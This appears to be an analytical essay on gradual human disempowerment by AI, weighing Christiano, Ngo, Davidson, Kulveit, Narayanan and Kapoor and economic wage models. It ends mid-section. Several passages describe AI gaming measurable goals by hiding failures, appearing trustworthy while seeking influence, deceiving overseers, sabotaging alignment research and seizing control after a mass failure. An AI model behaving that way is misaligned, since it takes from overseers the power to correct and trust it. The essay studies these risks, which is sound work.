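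Suppose a tax office replaces 5,000 assessors with software that makes more mistakes but costs a tenth as much. In the first year, the office could hire the assessors back. Twenty years later, most of them have retired, colleges have stopped teaching tax assessment, and the tax rules have become so intricate that only the software can apply them. The software is now much better than anyone the office could hire, even though it is still worse than the old assessors were.

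The reply works only if rebuilding the skill takes longer than people can manage without the service. If training new assessors takes three years and the government can borrow enough to cover only one year without tax revenue, it can't switch the software off. The skill must also have disappeared nearly everywhere, or the office could hire assessors from a neighboring country. The skill would disappear that widely only if nearly everyone had found the software worth using. For a whole society to become this dependent, AI would have to be competitive at a wide range of work, even if it was never as good as a trained person. That makes the view close to that of Kulveit and colleagues.

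Even a very dependent society could take work back from AI gradually. The tax office could keep the software running while it simplified the rules and trained 500 assessors a year, and take over after a decade. Dependence makes the loss of control permanent only if something keeps blocking such plans. One obstacle is cost, since trainees who duplicate the software's work are an easy target for budget cuts. Another is that people may not notice a problem, like the Claude users who adopted false beliefs and stayed pleased. The users who regretted their actions gave lower ratings, so people do seem to notice when relying on AI has gone badly for them. Absurd tax bills would probably cause an outcry and lead the office to start hiring, but merely mediocre software might stay in place for decades.

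## The view that slow loss of control needs AI as capable as a takeover does

The tax office could plan to take its work back because its software did nothing to prevent this. In Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, AI systems do eventually obstruct people, who have little hope of overruling them. These systems are roughly as capable as those in a takeover scenario, and one of the essay's two stories ends in something very like a takeover. The essay is usually remembered for describing slow failure, which can make its AI sound less capable than it is. Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, Christiano assumes that people have failed to achieve intent alignment.

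### Measurable goals and influence-seeking systems

The slower scenario starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try hundreds of messages on people like Bob and keep the ones that work. It can't easily test whether it helped Bob work out which candidate would create the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes easily measured goals far easier to pursue, because it can search through an enormous number of strategies for ones that improve the measurement.

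A police force judged on complaints and on how safe people say they feel might begin by preventing burglaries, but eventually it gets better numbers by hiding its failures and intimidating people who complain. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to do good with the money, but their advisers mislead them about what it achieves.

In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people fix these problems for a while by choosing better measures and banning the worst tricks. Then the systems become too complex for human reasoning, so people rely on AI to fix the problems and judge that AI by something measurable too. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Many people do get richer, and well-informed people disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

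His other story, "going out with a bang", is about AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would score well, because doing good work is a good way to gain more influence. Testing for trustworthiness may not help, because such a system would have a strong incentive to look trustworthy. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default.

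These systems behave well as long as people could recover from a mass failure of automation. Once people can no longer recover, the systems have more to gain from controlling what happens after such a failure. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then make a few systems fail, and the disruption could make others fail by putting them in conditions they were never trained for. Control could also be lost more quietly, with military leaders giving an order, finding that nobody carries it out, and running into the same problem when they try to respond.

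A slow loss of control and a takeover can happen in the same world. Influence-seeking systems gain their positions during the slow period by being useful, and Christiano warns of a "rapid phase transition" if they become entrenched.

### Ngo's objection and Christiano's answer

About two years later, Richard Ngo criticized the slower story. He took it to be about narrow AI, tools that push up one number and have no broader goals or plans, and he doubted that such tools could do what the story describes. For example, a system learning by trial and error which kinds of extortion are profitable would have to wait months to find out which ones led to an arrest. A police AI that hid crime would have to keep surveys from revealing the crime while people were actively trying to uncover it.

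Ngo thought a slow loss of control would require AI that reasons about as powerfully and generally as a person. But an AI that flexible should also be able to learn a vague instruction such as "keep people safe", so it is unclear why it would try to improve complaint figures instead. If it does so because it learned the wrong goal and deceives its overseers, the slow scenario is the same as the usual worry about takeover.

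Christiano replied that he hadn't meant narrow AI. Ngo asked whether the systems in the slower story also understand the world in detail, and Christiano said yes. The developers are the ones using trial and error. They can't see what a system is aiming at, so they choose systems by their results, and a system that aims for high ratings can look just like one that aims to help.

They still disagreed about training. Ngo pointed out that people can study an AI far more thoroughly after its release than at each step of its training, and that whole academic fields might spend years studying the most powerful systems. A police AI trained on weekly complaint figures has had no practice at fooling a ten-year study, so it would probably have to do so through deliberate deception. Ngo found it hard to picture an AI that would do that but wouldn't also decide to take over. Christiano expected developers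 to close much of this gap by training on longer tasks, and thought they could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of year-long plans. Neither had evidence to settle the matter, though Ngo ended up much more sympathetic to the argument than when he started.

Christiano also agreed that a slow loss of control might end abruptly, unless people were too disorganized even to fight back. He thought this might be the most likely form of the catastrophe.

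He described that outcome in December 2021 on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP. In his example, 10 billion people share the world with 100 billion AI systems, each about as capable as a person. He expected that, by default, AI would run most of the militaries that matter. Trying to switch the systems off could lead to violence, but he expected people to make little effort to do so. He thought they would end up like a rich man who keeps giving his staff instructions, sees nothing happen, and can never find out whom to hold accountable.

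In Christiano's example, the same 100 billion systems produce either a slow drift or a violent conflict, depending mainly on whether people resist. The speed at which people lose control is therefore weak evidence of how capable the AI is.

Even so, a slow failure doesn't always need AI that could win a fight. A mediocre system can stay in charge without being able to defend itself if nobody ever tries to switch it off. But people could still change their minds, so the loss lasts only if they never try or if they try and fail. If the AI is very capable and misaligned, they are likely to fail. With weaker AI, something else has to keep them from succeeding, such as the lost skills at the tax office.

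### Would aligned AI protect people?

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, from August 2025, argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. After people's wages disappeared, aligned AI could invest for those who owned capital and warn them when a new law would weaken their position. If AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left.

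Davidson accepts that people without capital could lose nearly all their influence, but he doubts that everyone would. He thinks a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and that truthful, superintelligent assistants would tell them what was about to happen. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

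Kulveit replied that much depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks people could still lose control if it means that AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. If it means that AI carries out what humanity would want on reflection, or solves AI safety by itself, he agrees that the argument works only if AI is misaligned. Davidson answered that even with the weaker kind of alignment, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

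Investments are also only as safe as the state that protects them, though Davidson pointed out that this is already true. Duvenaud replied that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. He added that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, even with an AI adviser. Another commenter objected that such rules would keep out most AI systems too, so they would mainly favor people with access to the best investments, which would be the concentration of power that Davidson predicted.

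Davidson also expected people with money to keep control of culture, because they would decide what to buy. Kulveit thought this got the order wrong, since culture shapes what people want. For example, he said that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan can influence what Elon Musk thinks, even though their owners have almost no money. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produced culture, so they would still control this influence. Duvenaud was not reassured, because the systems' owners would still want clickbait if it made money.

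Kulveit's most important reply concerns whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the American state as a whole, officials might come to rubber-stamp whatever it produced. If it served the president personally, the country would have moved from a republic toward a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would fight that. Davidson asked why officials in the first case wouldn't see the problem coming and change the AI's goals. This is a good question because only the first case takes power from everyone, while the second leaves the president very powerful.

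Krueger answered that leaders might see the loss of control coming and accept it anyway. A ruler could decide to be rich and powerful for the next hundred years and let his AI do anything after that. Rivals who cared about the distant future would feel pressure to make similar deals, because without power now they would have none later. He also expected safe AI to perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competition would push people toward misaligned systems even if somebody knew how to build aligned ones. Davidson found this plausible but saw it as a story about competitive pressure to hand power to misaligned AI. He seems to be right, although the ruler's deal in Krueger's example doesn't depend on that pressure.

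Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop offering truthful AI on some topics because it makes them look bad. People who still warn of the danger are treated as political enemies. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must use systems that put more than 99% of their effort into things no human values. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought cultural change on that scale was unlikely.

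### How kings lost power

Kulveit compared the future of human owners and officials to what happened to the British monarchy. Early kings had a large say in what the tax authority collected and could spend the money. The authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he now has almost no say in what it collects or how the money is spent. Duvenaud made the same comparison in the interview excerpts that Wilbin published, asking how kings who once owned everything became figureheads with a very small share of the surplus.

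One commenter objected that kings did not lose power so peacefully. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded, James II was overthrown, the American colonies broke away through a war, and Louis XVI was beheaded too. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, perhaps because they knew what had happened to the others. On this reading, the matching AI scenario is that AI systems seize some countries by force and the rest then surrender. The AI systems would have to be able to win a war, or at least make people believe they could.

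British history partly supports each side. No law has abolished the royal veto, but no monarch has used it since Queen Anne in 1708. Force settled the main dispute over royal power in the 17th century, and much of the power that remained then faded through disuse. The comparison is also weaker because the people who took power from kings wanted it for themselves, and aligned AI would not. In Kulveit's account, states and companies fill that role, since they can outlast the people who run them and keep growing whether or not those people benefit.

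The commenter also thought that kings lost power partly because the best writers were commoners. The French court put up with Voltaire's hostile opinions because few of its supporters were as witty. AI could let anyone produce witty writing at little cost. Even if groups that favored human control paid for only 1% of AI-made content, that content might be about as engaging as the other 99%, and readers might well prefer it.

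### The capability window

AI that can replace a minister's advisers can probably also help the minister notice that she is losing control of her department and negotiate rules with other countries. If AI is aligned, a slow loss of control may therefore require AI that is capable enough to displace people but not capable enough to help them notice the danger and act together.

Davidson gives another reason to think the window might be narrow. During a slow loss of control, people could have millions of superintelligent AI systems, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, work on alignment for years. If those systems were fairly well aligned, they would improve alignment further. If they secretly sabotaged the research, the problem would be power-seeking AI. He doubts that AI would stay in between, slightly misaligned but not trying to take over, long enough to cause gradual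 disempowerment.

Rapid progress would also shorten the window. Christiano told Filan that his best guess was that one to five years would pass between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labor obsolete. If he is right, slow processes such as the retirement of a generation of tax assessors would hardly have started before much stronger AI arrived. But people would also have little time to act on its advice, and a legislature that takes four years to pass a major law could act too late even with excellent warnings.

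The window could be wider than Davidson thinks if the helpful abilities arrive late. Developers can most easily train AI on work they can check quickly, and companies pay for AI that handles accounts or writes software. It is much harder to check advice on whether a new way of running the civil service will still leave voters in control in 30 years. AI might therefore displace accountants well before it can give governments good advice about their future. METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that require judgment fits this pattern, though its tasks were about AI research and philosophy, not politics.

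People can also ignore good advice. Duvenaud agreed with Davidson that truthful, aligned advisers might be enough, but asked why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad ones today. He pointed to what the researcher Steve Byrnes calls "conservation of wisdom". If a leader mainly wants to hear that his plan is working, an AI that serves his preferences may help him believe it. Davidson thought advisers were less likely to give enough warning of relative disempowerment than of everybody's death, which makes sense because people who are comfortable have less reason to ask.

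Relying on AI advisers for protection also gives them more influence. Oberman concludes that a system that can only talk becomes an actor as its user stops second-guessing it, and that a safety check before release can miss this if it measures only the harm a single answer could do. A minister who has followed her AI adviser's warnings for ten years may no longer be able to tell when it has missed something.

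The window has an upper end only if AI's advice is honest and people can act on it together. If AI is misaligned, the window has no upper end, because more capable systems are harder to remove.

### Does collective action get easier as everyone gets smarter?

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that people would keep control if they all had capable AI representatives that were aligned to them. Duvenaud replied that even those representatives might not solve collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from shared restraint but each party is tempted to break it. He described this as the main point of disagreement, and said he wasn't certain whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

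His example is a group of local governments in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomats. The diplomats might find a deal that human negotiators had missed. They might also race to make binding threats first, or use other exotic strategies that prevent a settlement. A government with weaker diplomats might refuse a complicated power-sharing agreement because it feared the agreement would eventually leave it powerless.

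AI could make disarmament deals easier or harder to reach. Suppose two cities each spend $100 million a year on weapons. Disarming would save them $200 million in total, but inspections to prevent cheating would cost $250 million, so they keep arming. AI inspectors that cost only $20 million would make a deal worthwhile. But if AI also let a city rearm secretly in two weeks instead of two years, monthly inspections could come too late.

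The cities would also have to divide the remaining $180 million. Krueger notes that cooperation usually produces a bargaining problem with no clearly correct way to split the gains. Better negotiators on both sides might find a fair compromise sooner, or they might hold out longer.

Davidson's case against his own view also includes a problem of trust between AI systems. One country's AI can't be sure that another's will keep a promise unless it inspects the other system's code and training data. The second country won't allow this, because the inspecting AI might pass on its secrets. Davidson still leans toward optimism because only a few leaders would have to agree, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which gives each a reason to keep its word.

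Duvenaud thinks much depends on how much people must give up to coordinate, which he calls a tax. People may be fine if the tax is low, but if it is high they could "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". Environmental treaties suggest he is right to stress this. Governments understood the danger to the ozone layer and agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible, which relatively few companies made and which had affordable substitutes. They have also understood climate change for decades, but fossil fuels are much more expensive to replace and progress has been far slower. AI advisers would therefore probably help more by making agreements easier to keep than by explaining the danger again.

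Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that AI would strengthen harmful incentives but also help people see what was happening and coordinate, and that it was unclear which effect would be stronger. If the harmful incentives grow as fast as people's ability to coordinate, no level of AI capability is high enough to end the risk, even if the AI is aligned. If coordination improves faster, the dangerous period might last only a few years.

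Honest representatives could also fail because they have too little to bargain with. Duvenaud imagines monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some have human advocates who work for them, but the advocates can't make money as freely as other people and gradually become a small, weak interest group. Companies and the government keep bidding for the land or taxing it. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent. Davidson answered a similar comparison by pointing out that the human economy was never set up to serve monkeys, whereas an AI economy would start out serving people.

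An AI that faithfully helps its user can leave a bystander with less influence over what happens, even without any intent to harm. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies this in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds where agents move between squares. The damage depends on how the AI pursues its user's goal as well as on the layout of the world. The simulations are far simpler than an economy, and they focus on helping one main user. They don't show whether the bystander would be safe with an assistant of their own, the situation Greenblatt and Duvenaud disagree about.

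## The view that institutions, not capability, set the limit

The three views so far disagree about how capable AI must be, but all expect people to hand over work and decisions once it is capable enough. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they think the pace of adoption is limited by how fast people and organizations can change, and that easing any other limit would make little difference. They also think people can decide how much power AI gets along the way.

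### Four stages, two of them slow

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as software that drafts contracts. Adoption happens when a user, such as a law firm, decides to use the product. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and firms, habits and laws change to suit it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last two stages to take decades, however fast AI labs work.

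Their main example is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, left everything else where it was and gained little. The big gains didn't come until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to rebuild their factories around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models are harder to test. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to base its predictions partly on whether a doctor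 had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Slow adoption doesn't prevent gradual disempowerment, which is slow by definition. Electricity transformed factories even though it took decades. If a country took 40 years to hand its tax office, hospitals and courts to AI, its people would have more time to object than if it took five, but 40 years is also long enough for every tax assessor who was experienced at the start to retire. The case that institutions set the limit therefore depends on whether organizations will want to keep people in control.

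### Why organizations might keep people in control

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect people to approve every decision. They think such review either becomes a formality or loses out to a less safe competitor, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues argue. They have more confidence in audits, alarms that call in a person when a system behaves oddly, automatic cutoffs, and limits on which files and accounts a system can reach. A growing share of jobs would consist of this work, much as factory workers now monitor and program machines.

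They expect market forces to bring most of this about, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. But that reason gets weaker as AI gets better. Suppose a bank spends $2 million a year on staff who oversee its lending software, and they catch errors that would have cost $5 million. If a new model makes only a fifth as many errors, the same staff save the bank at most $1 million, so the bank has a business reason to let them go. Capability therefore still matters, because businesses have a market incentive to keep humans in control only while AI is unreliable enough to need watching.

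Human control would also be worthwhile if people working with AI did better than AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a chess player can do little better than defer to the machine, but they think few real-world tasks are like chess. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. If AI does pull well ahead, having a person second-guess it may add expense without improving the results.

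By 2026, Narayanan was stressing how much political work it would take to keep control. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, he said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, which self-improving AI could cause. He said the slowest stage, in which people reorganize their work, had not really started even in software engineering. He called a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned. He thought preventing it would take policy and politics, and that success was not guaranteed. He also tries to master a task before using AI for it, because otherwise he loses the little skill he has, a pattern he calls the "dependence spiral". His worries overlap with those of Kulveit and colleagues, but he is more hopeful that people can act on them.

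Narayanan and Kapoor also want to remove some of the obstacles that slow AI down. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call institutions an important source of stability but say they need serious reform. They criticize people who defend the status quo for its own sake, such as through bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. These may be good reforms, but if they succeed, human control will have to depend less on inertia and more on rules designed to protect it. Such rules may be hard to write. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the United States is "not great at normal policymaking", partly because so many people can now block a decision.

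### Conflict and backlash

Institutions can also change course because people are angry. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences centers his critique on this point in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He objects that the gradual scenarios contain only self-reinforcing feedback, as when companies lobby with the money they saved by replacing workers. But the same layoffs could also infuriate voters, who then elect a government that taxes the replacement software until companies start hiring again. Jedlička finds that Kulveit and colleagues discuss open conflict only in passing and assume that security forces equipped with AI would hold back a revolution.

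Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm laborers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. These examples are awkward for his argument because the textile industry mechanized anyway, and he concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. But many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or autonomy to it.

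Jedlička also expects different countries to take different paths. The European Union's worker protections might reduce the harm from job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both how companies use AI and what people say about it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of control, but Jedlička thinks it more likely that the process would vary by country and in some places stall or reverse.

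The "social singularity" in his title is a play on the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI advances so quickly that it transforms society. A social singularity happens when people's expectation of that point becomes powerful enough to redirect AI development or use, even if the technology never reaches it. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they believe a sound bank will fail, and so cause it to fail. With AI, the expectation might instead prevent the outcome. If enough people believed AI was about to take their jobs, they might get it restricted and keep their jobs.

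Expectations can also speed up the adoption of AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which employers and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over. If students avoid translation courses because they expect AI to take the jobs, there will soon be too few translators, and publishers will have to use AI even if it isn't very good at translating.

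Jedlička doesn't specify when a backlash would succeed. He accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out. His critique is therefore a good reason to think a slow loss of control is less likely than the original scenarios suggest, but it doesn't rule one out. A backlash would also raise the level of capability required, because AI or its owners would have to withstand riots, strikes and hostile elected governments. The stronger the backlash, the closer AI would have to be to the systems in Christiano's scenarios.

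### Resistance in 2026

Surveys regularly find that more Americans are concerned than excited about AI, among both Republicans and Democrats. A politician who wanted to restrict AI could find plenty of support. But these surveys don't measure how many people would change their vote over it, and someone can worry about AI and still use it at work every day.

Some of the resistance comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. This is the closest of the three to a social singularity, because the signers wanted to prepare for a stage of AI they saw coming. But they asked only for a way to slow down, not for companies to stop. The letter is also about how companies develop AI, so it would not directly affect an insurer that uses AI to settle claims.

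The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalize today's AI. If so, it would also affect ordinary users. If it stopped only stronger systems, companies could keep replacing people with existing models. The other views differ on whether that would be enough to cause a lasting loss of control.

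None of the three has yet changed how people use AI, but narrower measures have. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use it. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until late April. The authority acted without any mass movement behind it. Its order shows that a government can take a leading AI product out of use in its country, at least for a few weeks.

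### When competition defeats resistance

The usual reply to hopes of resistance is that competition will punish it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to punish anyone who resists replacing people, and Christiano expects it to punish countries that slow down. Some powerful people already think this way. According to Sinha's *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026), President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that slowing AI down would probably be good if the world could do it elegantly, but that without a coordinated global slowdown he saw companies continuing at breakneck speed.

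Competition is most powerful when rivals can easily take each other's customers and AI saves a lot of money. Suppose one restaurant payroll company uses AI for nearly everything and charges $100 a month, while another keeps a person on every account. If the second company charges $105, many restaurants may pay extra to have somebody to call, but most will leave if it charges $200. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the law can widen the price gap, since employers owe payroll taxes and a minimum wage for people but nothing comparable for software. Governments could narrow the gap by changing those taxes.

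The reply is much weaker when no rival can take over the work. Where the law allows only licensed doctors to prescribe a drug, an AI company can't win their patients by offering prescriptions at half the price. A national tax office has no competitors, so it can keep its assessors for as long as the government will pay them. But these protections do more to keep people in their jobs than to keep them using their own judgment. A doctor can still sign whatever the software recommends, and a tax office can keep all its staff but ignore their judgment.

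Joint rules can also remove the advantage of being careless. Narayanan and Kapoor point to steamboats, meatpacking, mining and aviation, where companies competed by skimping on safety until regulation made them bear the costs. Similarly, the self-driving car company Cruise expanded more aggressively than Waymo and had a worse safety record, then lost its license and fell behind.

Their counterexample is social media, where TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to respond, partly because it is hard to prove that a particular feed caused a particular harm. A gradual loss of influence looks more like this than like a car crash, because investigators can work out why a car hit a pedestrian but would find it much harder to show which product made voters matter less. Regulators may therefore find it harder to agree on rules against disempowerment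 than on rules against accidents.

Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for a race among countries, because the country that uses AI carelessly suffers most of the accidents. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, and that is where Christiano's argument is strongest. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they also warn that rivals can match the most advanced AI within months, so restrictions on models tend to erode. Rules about use are easier for one country to maintain, since it can insist on human judges no matter what models exist elsewhere.

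Falling behind is also less dangerous for a country than for a company. A company that can't match its rivals' prices may go bankrupt, but Japan's share of world output has fallen from about 18% in the mid-1990s to about 4%, and the Japanese still govern Japan. But Japan has had American military protection throughout. A country that restricted AI without a strong ally might remain comfortable for years and then find that it could not defend itself against a neighbor whose AI-equipped army was far better.

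## When AI work becomes cheaper than human work, and across how many tasks

AI can be cheaper than a person at a task even if it fails most of the time. Suppose a translation agency pays a person $100 to translate a contract (H). An AI attempt costs $2 (A), and checking it takes $13 of a person's time (C). If the check finds that the translation is bad, the agency pays a translator $100 to translate the contract from scratch.

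If the AI succeeds with probability p, a contract costs the agency A + C + (1 − p)H on average. That is less than H when p exceeds (A + C)/H, which is 15% in this example. An AI that gets one contract in six right would save the agency a little money.

| Contracts the AI gets right | Average cost per contract | Part that goes to people |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $100 | $98 |
| 50% | $65 | $63 |
| 90% | $25 | $23 |
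| 100% | $15 | $13 |

When the AI first becomes worth using, people still do nearly all the paid work. The amount paid for their work falls as the AI improves, but it can't fall below the $13 for checking unless the agency drops the check. Whether the agency does so depends on how reliable the AI is.

The formula assumes that the checker catches every bad translation. If she misses one in ten and each miss costs the agency $500 in compensation, the AI has to succeed about 39% of the time to be worth using. The formula also treats failed attempts as worthless, though they are often partly usable. If a translator could repair any bad draft for $50, the agency would save money even if the AI never got a contract right the first time.

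The best AI isn't always cheap. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) relays measurements in which Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task on a set of difficult tests. At that price, the agency would need a success rate of about 40% to save money, and even a perfect success rate wouldn't save money on a short contract that a person translates for $35. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

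Cheaper models can change this quickly. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. If the agency paid a twentieth of $26.54, or about $1.33, it would need a success rate of only 14%. The cost of checking accounts for nearly all of that 14%, so further cuts in the model's price would barely lower it.

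### Why the last few tasks matter

Most products require many tasks, so saving money on one of them doesn't make people dispensable. Economists call tasks complements when doing more of one makes the others more valuable. Suppose an architecture firm designs 10 houses a year, and each house requires ten tasks that take equal amounts of staff time. AI then takes over nine of them at almost no cost. If all the staff move to the tenth task, getting clients and planning officials to agree, the firm can design 100 houses a year. It can't design more until AI can do that task too. Automating 90% of the work therefore raises output at most tenfold, and automating 99% raises it at most a hundredfold.

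The meetings also become much more valuable. The other nine tasks now cost almost nothing, so clients pay almost entirely for the staff's time. If the same thing happened across the economy, most income would still go to people, and a strike would stop much more production than it does today. People could therefore have more bargaining power than they have now, even if AI did 90% of all work.

This good outcome depends on the displaced staff being able to do the remaining work. If only the senior partner can persuade planning officials, her hours limit the number of houses, and her former colleagues gain nothing from her success. The outcome also depends on clients still wanting the meetings. If they would accept a house without meetings, the firm no longer needs anybody for the tenth task.

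### Wages can collapse before automation is complete

The architecture example also assumes that AI's share of the work costs almost nothing, but that work requires computers, buildings and machines, which economists call capital. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a race between automation, which lowers wages, and the accumulation of capital, which raises them by complementing the remaining human tasks. If automation moves too quickly, wages may fall even if some tasks always need people.

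Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate this race. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do all the work people do. Tasks differ in complexity, and machines can do more complex ones every year. Besides a scenario of traditional automation, they simulate three faster ones:

- In the baseline AGI scenario, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The economy ends up growing by 18% a year.
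- In the aggressive scenario, the same process takes 5 years, and wages collapse after about 3.
- In the third scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but a long tail of tasks remains that machines can't do. Automation then slows down, capital catches up and wages start growing again.

Wages can collapse even while some work still needs people. Suppose there are 100 workers, and the tasks that only people can do keep 60 of them busy. The other 40 have to take work that machines can also do, and employers won't pay them more than a machine would cost. If workers can easily change jobs, these 40 will offer to do the jobs that need people for slightly more than they earn now, so everyone's wage falls to about what the machine costs.

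The simulations therefore give no fixed share of tasks at which people lose their economic power. The same share could be harmless if AI took 50 years to reach it but ruinous if it took 3. The 20-year and 5-year figures are assumptions, not forecasts. The third scenario also shows that a fall in wages need not be permanent, although people might give up a good deal of power before their wages recovered.

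### Computing costs set a ceiling on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where wages end up in the long run. Restrepo, a Yale economist and member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise him for defining AGI in economic terms. The definition doesn't require AI to be brilliant, and AI could meet it even if it needed a warehouse full of computers to match one bookkeeper.

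In the model, a worker earns at most the value of the computing that could do the same job. Suppose an hour of bookkeeping takes 10 units of computing, and each unit could produce $3 of something else. The bookkeeper can then earn up to $30 an hour, because above that her employer will use the computers. If new software does the same job with 2 units, her maximum wage falls to about $6 an hour, even if the software is no better at bookkeeping than the old version.

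Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, delivering goods, making decisions and policing. Supplementary work might include hospitality, literature and design. AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but may leave some supplementary work entirely to them. Even then, pay for that supplementary work has a ceiling, because a high enough wage would make it worth automating.

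Computing keeps growing and human labor doesn't, so labor's share of total income shrinks toward zero. Kulveit and colleagues note that this share has stayed around 60% in the United States for over a century.

The process could take a long time. Restrepo estimates from 2023 data that all the computers in the economy can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and his lowest estimate for a human brain is 10¹⁵. By these estimates, 8 billion people have about 8,000 times the computing power of all the computers. The comparison is very rough, because AI may need far fewer operations than a brain to do a particular job, and the supply of chips has grown quickly since 2023.

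In Restrepo's model, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. He argues that they won't accept less because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. This fails if they need something scarce that the AI economy also uses, such as land. That exception probably also explains much of the difference from Korinek and Suh, in whose model workers need capital that automated production can use instead. The land case is the one that could lead to absolute disempowerment. Restrepo replies that the total of wages and returns to land would still rise, but workers who rent don't receive the returns to land, so they could still be worse off.

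High wages during the transition can also be misleading. If computing is scarce, AI takes over gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If computing is plentiful and only the software is missing, a skill can become very well paid because it is the last thing AI can't do, then lose that premium as soon as somebody writes the software. The architects' pay, for example, could peak just before AI can handle the meetings.

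### Does comparative advantage protect people?

Comparative advantage could still leave people some work, because even very capable AI can't do everything at once. Benzell and Fradkin discuss this idea in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, using an analogy with people and ants. Ants are small and weak, but a person's time is limited, so there might be something worth paying ants to do. Similarly, a computer can't design chips while it keeps the books, so it may be better to leave the books to people.

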